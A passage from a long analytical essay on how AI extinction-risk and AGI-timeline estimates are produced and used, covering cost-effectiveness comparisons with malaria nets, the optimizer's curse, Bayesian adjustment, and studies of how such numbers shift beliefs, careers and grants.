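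His third correction is that people may not fill the space available. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most developed countries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections he cites, calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a forum post, discusses a 2025 chapter in which Alexandrie and Eden make a related case. Projecting birth rates over many centuries is very speculative. But even with 30 billion future people, and without counting anyone alive today, the economist's $1 billion saves a life for about $880 if the risk is 0.38%. A shrinking population therefore removes the astronomical numbers of future people, but nets still don't come out ahead.

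A model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney shows how much the result can depend on events thousands of years away. He compares spending $1 million on present health with spending it on raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The survival spending does more good if the later extinction risk is below 1.34% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold falls to 0.145%. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100, if it continued at the same yearly rate forever, would be just below the first threshold and about nine times the second. The ranking would then depend on how long settlers stay on each planet, which surveys of AI researchers can't help estimate.

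### What an earlier date changes

If the economist counts only people now alive, a catastrophe in 2035 is worse than one in 2070, because more of them would still be alive then. If she counts 10^14 future lives, 35 years make almost no difference to what is at stake. The arrival date then matters mainly because it sets a deadline for her work.

Suppose someone can start work now at her present level of skill, or train for five years and then achieve twice as much each year. If the AI arrives T years from now, and work stops helping at that point, starting now gives T units of work and training first gives 2(T − 5). Training first is better only if T is more than ten. If the AI arrives in 2030, she won't have finished training, so she will have produced nothing. If it arrives in 2042, the latest date from AI Impacts, training first gives 22 units and starting now gives 16. An early date makes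 the problem more urgent, but it also rules out some of the best ways to work on it, such as training first.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a graduate's similar choice between training as a development economist and as an AI safety researcher, and favour safety research. Their estimate covers the coming century as a whole, so it doesn't account for an AI system that arrives before the graduate finishes training.

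They also suggest that donors could invest money now and spend it when better opportunities appear. At a real return of 5%, a fund grows by 63% in ten years. If a dollar achieves as much then as it does now, waiting is better only if there is at least a 61% chance that the AI hasn't arrived by 2036. Eli Lifland's August forecast gave an even chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which favours spending now. An expert who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 should probably save. These forecasts concern different milestones, but in both cases the date mainly affects how to work on AI risk. An early date moves AI risk below bed nets only if the work is slow and the two causes were fairly close to begin with.

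### Which numbers decide the ranking

Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Values compared | Effect on the value of AI work | What forecasters have been asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Three forecasters' August dates, for work finished in January 2030 | About 4-fold | Many surveys and models |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.38% or 10% | 26-fold | Many surveys and panels |
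| Share of risk that $1 billion removes | 0.001% or 1% | 1,000-fold | Only the effect of a worldwide effort |
| Risk per century after a two-century peril | 1% or 0.01% | 100-fold | Nothing directly |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion or 10^24 | More than 100 trillion-fold | Nothing directly |

The range for the third row is a guess because there is no survey to narrow it. The range for the risk of catastrophe would also be much wider if the public's answers in odds were credible. Researchers have put most of their effort into the first two inputs, but these decide the ranking only in a fairly narrow set of cases. The risk matters a great deal to someone who counts only people now alive and accepts the 1%. If the risk is constant in every century, it nearly cancels out, and if 10^24 lives are at stake, almost any value gives the same ranking.

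The share of risk removed matters in every version, but it is very hard to obtain from a survey. If $1 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk, the risk falls to 9.9%. Asking experts for the risk with and without the money wouldn't reveal that difference, because a small change in wording can move their answers by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers would do better to ask about the steps between the spending and the drop in risk, such as whether a particular safety method will work on the next generation of systems and whether the leading companies will adopt it.

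## Whether and how to act on weakly grounded probabilities

Both the economist and governments considering limits on AI have to choose before anyone answers those questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base such limits on any published probability of extinction.

One argument against acting on these estimates is that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If the state stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it harms the companies and their users now, and it owes them reasons they can examine. A survey median isn't such a reason, because nobody can trace how it follows from evidence.

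Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying such a number by enormous stakes. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. Similarly, if all future lives are counted, almost any probability of extinction from AI makes it everybody's top priority. They add that even a 1% risk to people alive today would seem to justify drastic measures, such as halting AI development.

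The comparison with Pascal is fair for calculations that assume 10^24 future lives, but much less fair for the 1% risk, because people often pay to avoid a 1% chance of disaster, and a government that learned the true figure was one in a billion could reasonably change its mind. The remaining objection to the 1% figure is that nobody has good evidence for it.

The two authors accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Choosing a career is a private decision, so the economist may take a job in AI safety based on a guess. But if the job is to campaign for restrictions on AI, the restrictions still have to meet the public standard.

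### Leaving out the number doesn't remove the guess

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that governments have no alternative to guessing, because every policy is a bet on how the future will go. If $1 billion of AI work removes 1% of the risk, a government that would pay $2 million to save a life should fund it at any risk above 1 in 160,000. A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the work as too expensive is assuming the risk is lower than that. She may be right, but citizens can't examine that assumption unless she states it.

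Grace would rather people use the survey numbers as a prompt for more careful analysis than act on the exact figures. Her reply is a good answer to people who think they can avoid guessing, but it doesn't fully answer the point about legitimacy, because someone who loses access to a model can still ask why the government's guess should override their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures to prevent harm from superintelligent AI also relies on guesses. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that such measures would make things much worse, but say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A reader of their earlier essay objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

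Defenders of forecasting add that numbers can be useful even for an event with no close precedent. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% on 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. The numbers let readers see the danger growing, which is hard to convey with a phrase like Biden's. But these forecasters got new evidence about Russia's intentions every week, and forecasters of extinction have nothing comparable.

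Contradictions are also easier to find when people state probabilities as numbers. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack by AI, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The possibility of an attack then contributes 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is ten times her stated total. If she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead, the contradiction would have been hard to notice.

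Other people treat ignorance as reassuring. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that society should go ahead with it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replies that if astronomers saw a huge alien ship approaching, our ignorance of its purpose wouldn't make it safe. He adds that we couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might do and conclude that they have a 1% chance of killing us, because the hundred things needn't be equally likely.

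Alexander thinks that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. His own objection to counting possibilities also applies here. Extinction gets 50% if the future is divided into extinction and survival, but a third if it is divided into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* concludes more modestly that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

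### How much confidence a probability deserves

An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election because thorough research shows an even race, or because she knows nothing about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish the probability from the confidence it deserves. They divide confidence into three parts: how much the estimate rests on evidence about the particular case, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how much the estimate would be likely to change with further study.

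In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a site in Syria belonged to a nuclear weapons programme. But they had found no other parts of the programme, so the director of the CIA told President Bush that he had low confidence in the conclusion, and Bush decided not to attack. President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 60% to 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound. Obama first asked for more information, then ordered a raid once officials had run out of good ways to get it.

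Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether these distinctions matter to people who make such decisions. They gave 223 national security professionals three imaginary cases, including a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and each part of confidence. All of these factors affected the answers. The prospect of learning more had at least twice as much effect on willingness to delay as on any other judgement, such as whether acting was ethical. The experiment did not test whether these responses were wise.

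Under standard decision theory, two probabilities of 50% should lead to the same immediate choice, however much evidence lies behind each. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects this and recommends more hesitation when the reasoning is weak. Part of the disagreement disappears if a careful forecaster would have moved the weakly supported 50% towards the base rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of AI risk do badly on evidence and on agreement. Whether to wait for better estimates is less clear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the answer to one of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap between sceptics and worried experts by only about 5%. If that is typical, the economist would gain little by waiting for a better probability of catastrophe. She could learn much more about the arrival date by waiting,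 provided the AI doesn't arrive first, since forecasts of that date moved by years within a few months in 2026.

Stating a probability may itself mislead people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI while giving a 15% chance of doom. But *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that researchers have rarely tested rigorously whether precise probabilities bias decision makers. Officials' untrained judgement isn't a safe alternative. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* examined more than 60,000 judgements by security officials from over forty countries and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

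### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if every estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one in a list is probably too high, because overestimating an option helps it reach the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate.

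In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With thirty options, it would be about 2. If the errors are typically factors of 100, as they easily could be for speculative causes, the best-looking of three equally good causes will typically seem about 50 times better than it is, and the best-looking of thirty about 12,000 times better.

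The effect favours causes with weak evidence. Suppose the economist knows exactly how much good malaria nets do, and compares them with ten speculative causes that are in fact just as good. If each of the ten has an even chance of looking better than nets, nets will come first only about once in a thousand comparisons.

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation ranked AI far above nets, pandemics and asteroids, and AI also had the weakest evidence. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if AI work really were the best option. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some of the simulated figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true differences between options grow. Errors shared between options also matter less. If the economist overestimates the number of future lives, she exaggerates the value of AI work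 and pandemic work equally, so the error doesn't affect her choice between them, though it does affect the comparison with nets.

### Adjusting an estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for how good options of that kind usually are. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed a similar adjustment for charities. His example is a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average rating, to each beer's real reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

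For charities, Karnofsky replaces the number of reviews with the size of the likely error. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and e, then

adjusted value = (prior mean × e² + estimate × s²) ÷ (s² + e²)

Suppose the economist measures value in powers of ten, so that 0 means as good as nets and 3 means 1,000 times as good. Her prior for speculative projects has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so she expects about two thirds of them to be between a tenth and ten times as good as nets. She then estimates that AI work is worth 3, with an error of 2. The adjusted value is (0 × 4 + 3 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6, or about 4 times as good as nets.

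| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Error in the estimate | Adjusted value | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 250 times as good |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 32 times |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 times |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 32 times |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 times |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 times |

Every row estimates that AI work is 1,000 times as good as nets, yet AI work ranks below nets if the typical speculative project is only a tenth as good as nets. The economist has to choose the prior herself, so she faces the reference class problem. Karnofsky admits that people can rarely justify a prior formally. He prefers an openly stated intuition to a rough formula, though he recognises that an intuition can be an excuse for believing what one likes.

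A second estimate helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. Two independent estimates of 3, each with an error of 2, would raise the adjusted value from 0.6 to 1, which means ten times as good as nets. Two estimates that rely on the same survey would hardly raise it.

The "4 times" figure is also a median, not an expected value. The adjusted value still has a standard deviation of about 0.9 powers of ten, and the small chance that AI work is worth hundreds or thousands of times as much as nets raises its mean to about 33 times. Someone who wants to save the most lives on average should use the mean.

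The result also depends on the shape of the prior. Karnofsky discusses a stranger who threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless given money, and he measures the benefit of paying on an ordinary scale rather than in powers of ten. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the claimed benefit is X with an error of X, the adjusted benefit is X/(X² + 1). A claimed benefit of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 to about 0.001, so bigger claims deserve less attention.

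In a comment on the post, Toby Ord objected that a bell curve is the wrong prior for such cases, even on a scale of powers of ten. On an ordinary scale, a bell curve implies a chance of less than one in 10^23 that an action is more than ten standard deviations better than average, so it nearly rules out extraordinary actions before any evidence is considered. If the prior gives such actions a higher probability, a very high estimate of an action's value can stay high after adjustment. Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, but he described this as a way of calculating expected value correctly, not a reason to stop maximising it.

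The adjustment also goes wrong if the economist applies it to an estimate that already includes it. A superforecaster who says 0.38% may already have moved her number towards what usually happens. *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) argues more broadly that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic because it needs precise figures for uncertainties that people understand poorly.

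### Ranges instead of single probabilities

If no single number is justified, the economist could use a range. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction between 0.01% and 10%, counts only people now alive, and still assumes that $1 billion of AI work removes 1% of the risk. That work would save between 8,000 and 8 million lives, compared with about 182,000 if she spent the money on nets.

Under one rule, she rejects an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. Here that leaves both options open, so the rule doesn't settle which to choose. It can also permit poor choices. Suppose an event has a probability between 30% and 70%. One ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the event happens, and another costs $40 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Each could be worth as little as $30, so the rule lets her refuse both when they are offered separately, even though buying both would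 guarantee a $20 profit.

Under a more cautious rule, she should choose the option with the best worst case, but which option that is depends on what she counts. If she counts the lives her money saves, the worst case for AI work is 8,000 lives saved, so she should buy nets. If she counts how many people survive overall, the worst case is a 10% risk of extinction, and at that risk she should fund AI work.

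The ends of the range are also judgements. If she raised the lower end to 0.3%, AI work would beat nets across the whole range and the problem would disappear.

### Spreading resources across causes

She could also divide the money:

| How she spends $1 billion | Lives saved if the risk is 0.01% | Lives saved if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All on nets | 182,000 | 182,000 |
| Half on each | 95,000 | 4.1 million |
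| All on AI work | 8,000 | 8 million |

Splitting the money gives her at least half of the best possible result in both cases. But if she thinks the two risks are equally likely, putting everything into AI work saves about twice as many lives on average as splitting it. So wanting to save the most lives is not by itself a reason to split the money.

Donors have more reason to spread money across causes when returns diminish, because the first $100 million spent in a field may achieve more than the tenth $100 million. Funding several causes also lets a donor learn which ones work. One person can't easily divide a career this way, but a large group can divide its members among several causes.

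### Choosing what is good over the whole range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense under many estimates of AI risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Some of their opponents also favour this approach. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) report considerable agreement on near-term policy between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't.

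As a general test, though, "helpful even if the risk is negligible" is too strict. Fire insurance fails it, because the premium is wasted if the house was never going to burn. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Governments may also fail to adopt the moderate policies in time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that if policymakers keep neglecting resilience, events may force them to take the extraordinary measures its authors want to avoid.

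For the economist, work on detecting and containing new diseases is worthwhile over nearly the whole range. It would help against a natural pandemic or an attack with engineered diseases by terrorists or an AI system, so its value depends less on any one probability. It would do little to stop AI systems from taking permanent control without using disease.

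## What the numbers have done to beliefs, careers and grants

The economist has examined each number with unusual care, but most people come across them as a single figure in a news story. Suppose a student reads that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, raises her own estimate from 1% to 5%, and applies for a job in AI safety. To conclude that the survey led to her application, we would need to show that it changed her estimate, that the new estimate made her apply, and that she wouldn't have applied anyway, perhaps because a friend already worked there. There is some evidence on changes of belief, but much less on decisions.

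### Before and after a talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's estimates changed. Kestin and Soares asked AI Impacts' general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%".

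About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Measured by the midpoint of each range, their median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Those who had known least about the subject changed their answers most.

| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
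|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience wasn't typical. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they had all kept their original estimates, the mean rise across everyone surveyed would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

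There was also no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, though the survey was anonymous. The table shows that people who reported knowing least beforehand changed their estimates most, which is some evidence that the arguments mattered, since they would have been new to those people. But newcomers may also be more eager to agree with a speaker, and people rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, when a surprising talk could have made it seem smaller.

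People also became more confident, and newcomers' confidence rose the most. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with people updating their beliefs on what they had heard, but it is equally consistent with people being impressed by a fluent speaker. Neither explanation helps the economist judge whether 70% is a better estimate than 50%.

### Experiments with arguments and dates

An informal poll by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, found much smaller changes. Members of the American public estimated the risk, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. One argument was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The other ten raised the average estimate by only about 1.3%. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same.

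The argument that experts are worried did worst, although campaigners often use it. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggests this was because respondents read that experts give extinction a "substantial" probability, for example 5%, when the median respondent had started at 11%. Someone who had answered 11% might reasonably lower their estimate on learning that experts say 5%, or might move towards 5% simply because they had just seen that number, which psychologists call anchoring.

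These results are fragile. Only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments, and AI Impacts doesn't say whether it assigned the arguments at random. People rated the music argument among the most compelling. In an earlier round that printed counterarguments below the arguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. A better test of anchoring would tell one random group that experts say 5% and another that they say 30%, then compare the two groups' answers.

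Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale. Their views didn't change significantly. But with about 28 people per passage, chance alone could produce a gap of around 0.6 points between two groups, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

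Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety, and suggested that teaching its basic concepts would help. The correlation only weakly supports this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the largest relevant experiment on timelines, in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment but had no detectable effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Earlier dates didn't produce more concern than later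 ones.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that people may have found that forecast more believable than one of imminent upheaval. They ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. If the four groups were equal in size, chance could have produced a gap of up to about six percentage points between any two of them on a yes-or-no question. The experiment might therefore have missed a small effect on policy views, but probably not a large one.

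People's views may also have had little room to change. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that most were already pessimistic about what AI would do to jobs, though they knew little about it. Someone who already expects the worst and wants the government to act has no reason to change her politics after reading a forecast date.

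Warnings of extinction don't seem to mobilise people well either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Some of them work for campaign groups, so they had a practical interest in finding the most effective message. But such warnings may do less harm than critics fear. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who read about long-term dangers remained just as aware of present ones.

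### Career choices

None of these experiments tracked participants' careers. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good through their work, presents risk estimates alongside career advice. Its article *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* discusses a poll about the causes of extinction, compares the public's fears with Toby Ord's estimate for asteroids, and then directs readers to a guide to careers that reduce existential risk. Ord advises the organisation.

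Timelines have also influenced 80,000 Hours' own plans. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to AGI, partly because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030. It might have made the same decision without any published forecast, since its staff could see for themselves how fast AI was improving.

This shows that recruiters use the numbers, but not that anyone changes careers because of them. Asking members of the effective altruism movement why they switched to AI wouldn't settle that question. Someone who changed careers after reading *The Precipice* may remember the 1 in 10, but the book's arguments might have persuaded her without it. Such a survey would also miss everyone who read the number and didn't change careers.

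A careers organisation could test whether the estimates affect career choices by sending a random half of its new subscribers an article with the estimates and the other half the same article without them, then counting applications for AI safety jobs a year later. The most similar study under way is *Anticipating AI*, a registered randomised trial of how beliefs about AI progress affect what people decide to learn. That decision is much closer to choosing a career than stating an opinion about basic income is. The trial is scheduled to run from July 2025 to the end of September 2026, and the researchers are keeping its details hidden so that participants don't find out what it measures.

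### A funder that published its thresholds

The one unusually clear case involving grants is a contest that the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in September 2022. It offered prizes to anyone who could change the fund's mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, published his own probabilities and the levels an essay would have to move them to in order to win. He defined AGI roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

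| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

He wrote that better answers could change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". Moving the first probability from 15% to 10% would not have won any of the threshold prizes, partly because he expected large shifts to have much clearer consequences for the fund's work.

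The fund's mission was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, so the probabilities mattered mainly for how it would divide its money among threats to the future and among different ways of working on AI. He was probably not weighing AI work against malaria nets. If an essay had persuaded him to lower the first probability to 3% and leave the others unchanged, his 20% chance of AGI by 2043 would still have put the overall risk at 0.6% or more, above the 0.23% at which AI work overtook nets in the earlier calculation for people now alive.

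Beckstead based his numbers on Davidson's 8% for AGI by 2036, Cotra's biological anchors, and Carlsmith's probabilities, which he found reasonable, though perhaps a little low overall. He called the results fair betting odds and said they did not come from detailed models confirmed by data. Published estimates therefore informed a funder's thinking through one person's judgement of them.

He worried that entrants wouldn't trust the fund to admit a mistake after it had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI. The fund therefore planned to have an independent panel of superforecasters review some entries, and the panel could award further prizes. But FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest's December deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. The contest therefore never showed whether the fund would have moved its money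 if an essay had crossed a threshold.

By then, some people had already written essays. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a replacement contest and accepted work posted after 23 September 2022, partly so that those essays wouldn't go to waste. The new contest offered much less money, $225,000 across six prizes, and judged entries by how much they informed the panel's thinking. An essay could do this by changing a judge's probabilities, but also by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux.

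Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 entries. Freitas-Groff's entry on reference classes won a second prize of $37,500, and Froolow's simulation, entered under the name Alex Bates, won a third prize of $25,000. One of the two first prizes went to an essay that used interest rates to argue that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. The argument is that investors who did expect it would have less reason to save, because they would expect to be either much richer or dead, and this should push interest rates up. Critics replied that most investors had never thought about transformative AI.

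Most of the winners argued for a lower risk or a later date, so a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy's views had changed. Schukraft replied that opinions varied among its staff, and that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton", even for the judges. He had expected the winners to be more sceptical than the judges, because the contest was meant to find challenges to their views. The blogger Zvi complained that outsiders couldn't tell which winning arguments the judges had accepted.

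Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, and AI experts put it at 6%. Both figures are below the 7% that would have won $500,000 from Beckstead, and his definition of AGI closely matched the tournament's. But his question also covered permanent losses short of extinction, and the forecasters would have had to persuade him with their reasons.

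The judges' reaction may mean that their views were well supported and survived 135 challenges, or that the estimates had little to do with why they funded AI work. A funder could distinguish between these explanations by stating in advance which grants it would drop at which probability. The Future Fund took a step towards this by setting thresholds, but it did not name any grants.

### When estimates feed later estimates

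Published numbers may also affect later ones. A survey median could attract worried people into AI research, where they would answer later surveys and raise the median further. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours do quote estimates when they recruit, but whether this draws people into AI research is unknown.

Recruits can enter later samples. Grace and colleagues invite researchers based on where they have published, so a safety researcher who publishes at those venues qualifies. Between the last two rounds, the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. To explain that rise alone, recruits would have to make up about 7.5% of the later sample, or some 119 of its 1,580 people, even if every one of them put the risk that high. That is a lot of new researchers for little more than a year, especially as most people need longer than that to train and publish.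 Over a decade the effect could be larger. AI Impacts could measure it by asking respondents whether concern about AI risk brought them into the field.

Published medians could also anchor forecasters directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Every participant in the 2022 tournament received the same list of earlier estimates, so nobody can tell what they would have forecast without it. Their forecasts hardly converged over months of debate, which suggests that other people's numbers had limited influence on participants who had already formed a view. Numbers they saw before forming a view could have influenced them more.

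Language models may also spread published estimates, since they probably repeat them when asked about extinction. The same review describes Real-Time AI Delphi, a method in which generative AI models help experts reach a consensus. If a model gives such a panel a risk estimate of 10% because it was trained on the surveys, the panel's answer will partly repeat the survey results.

Many of the estimates are also linked by funding. Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson all wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy. According to Schukraft, it also recommended $6.3 million in grants in December 2022 for the Forecasting Research Institute's later work. It didn't specifically fund the 2022 tournament, whose superforecasters gave much lower estimates than Open Philanthropy's staff tended to, so the funding hasn't simply produced agreement. But a small group of people has read, reviewed and paid for many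 of the same estimates.

The economist risks counting one piece of evidence several times. Suppose she starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and reads three reports that each seem to double the odds. If the reports are independent, she should end at 8 to 19, or about 30%. If the figures in the second and third were copied from the first, she should end at 2 to 19, or about 10%. Copying can also pull estimates down, as it may have done when the poll's respondents read that experts say 5%. Forecasters could make this easier to correct by writing down their own estimate before looking at anyone else's, then publishing both that estimate and their final one.
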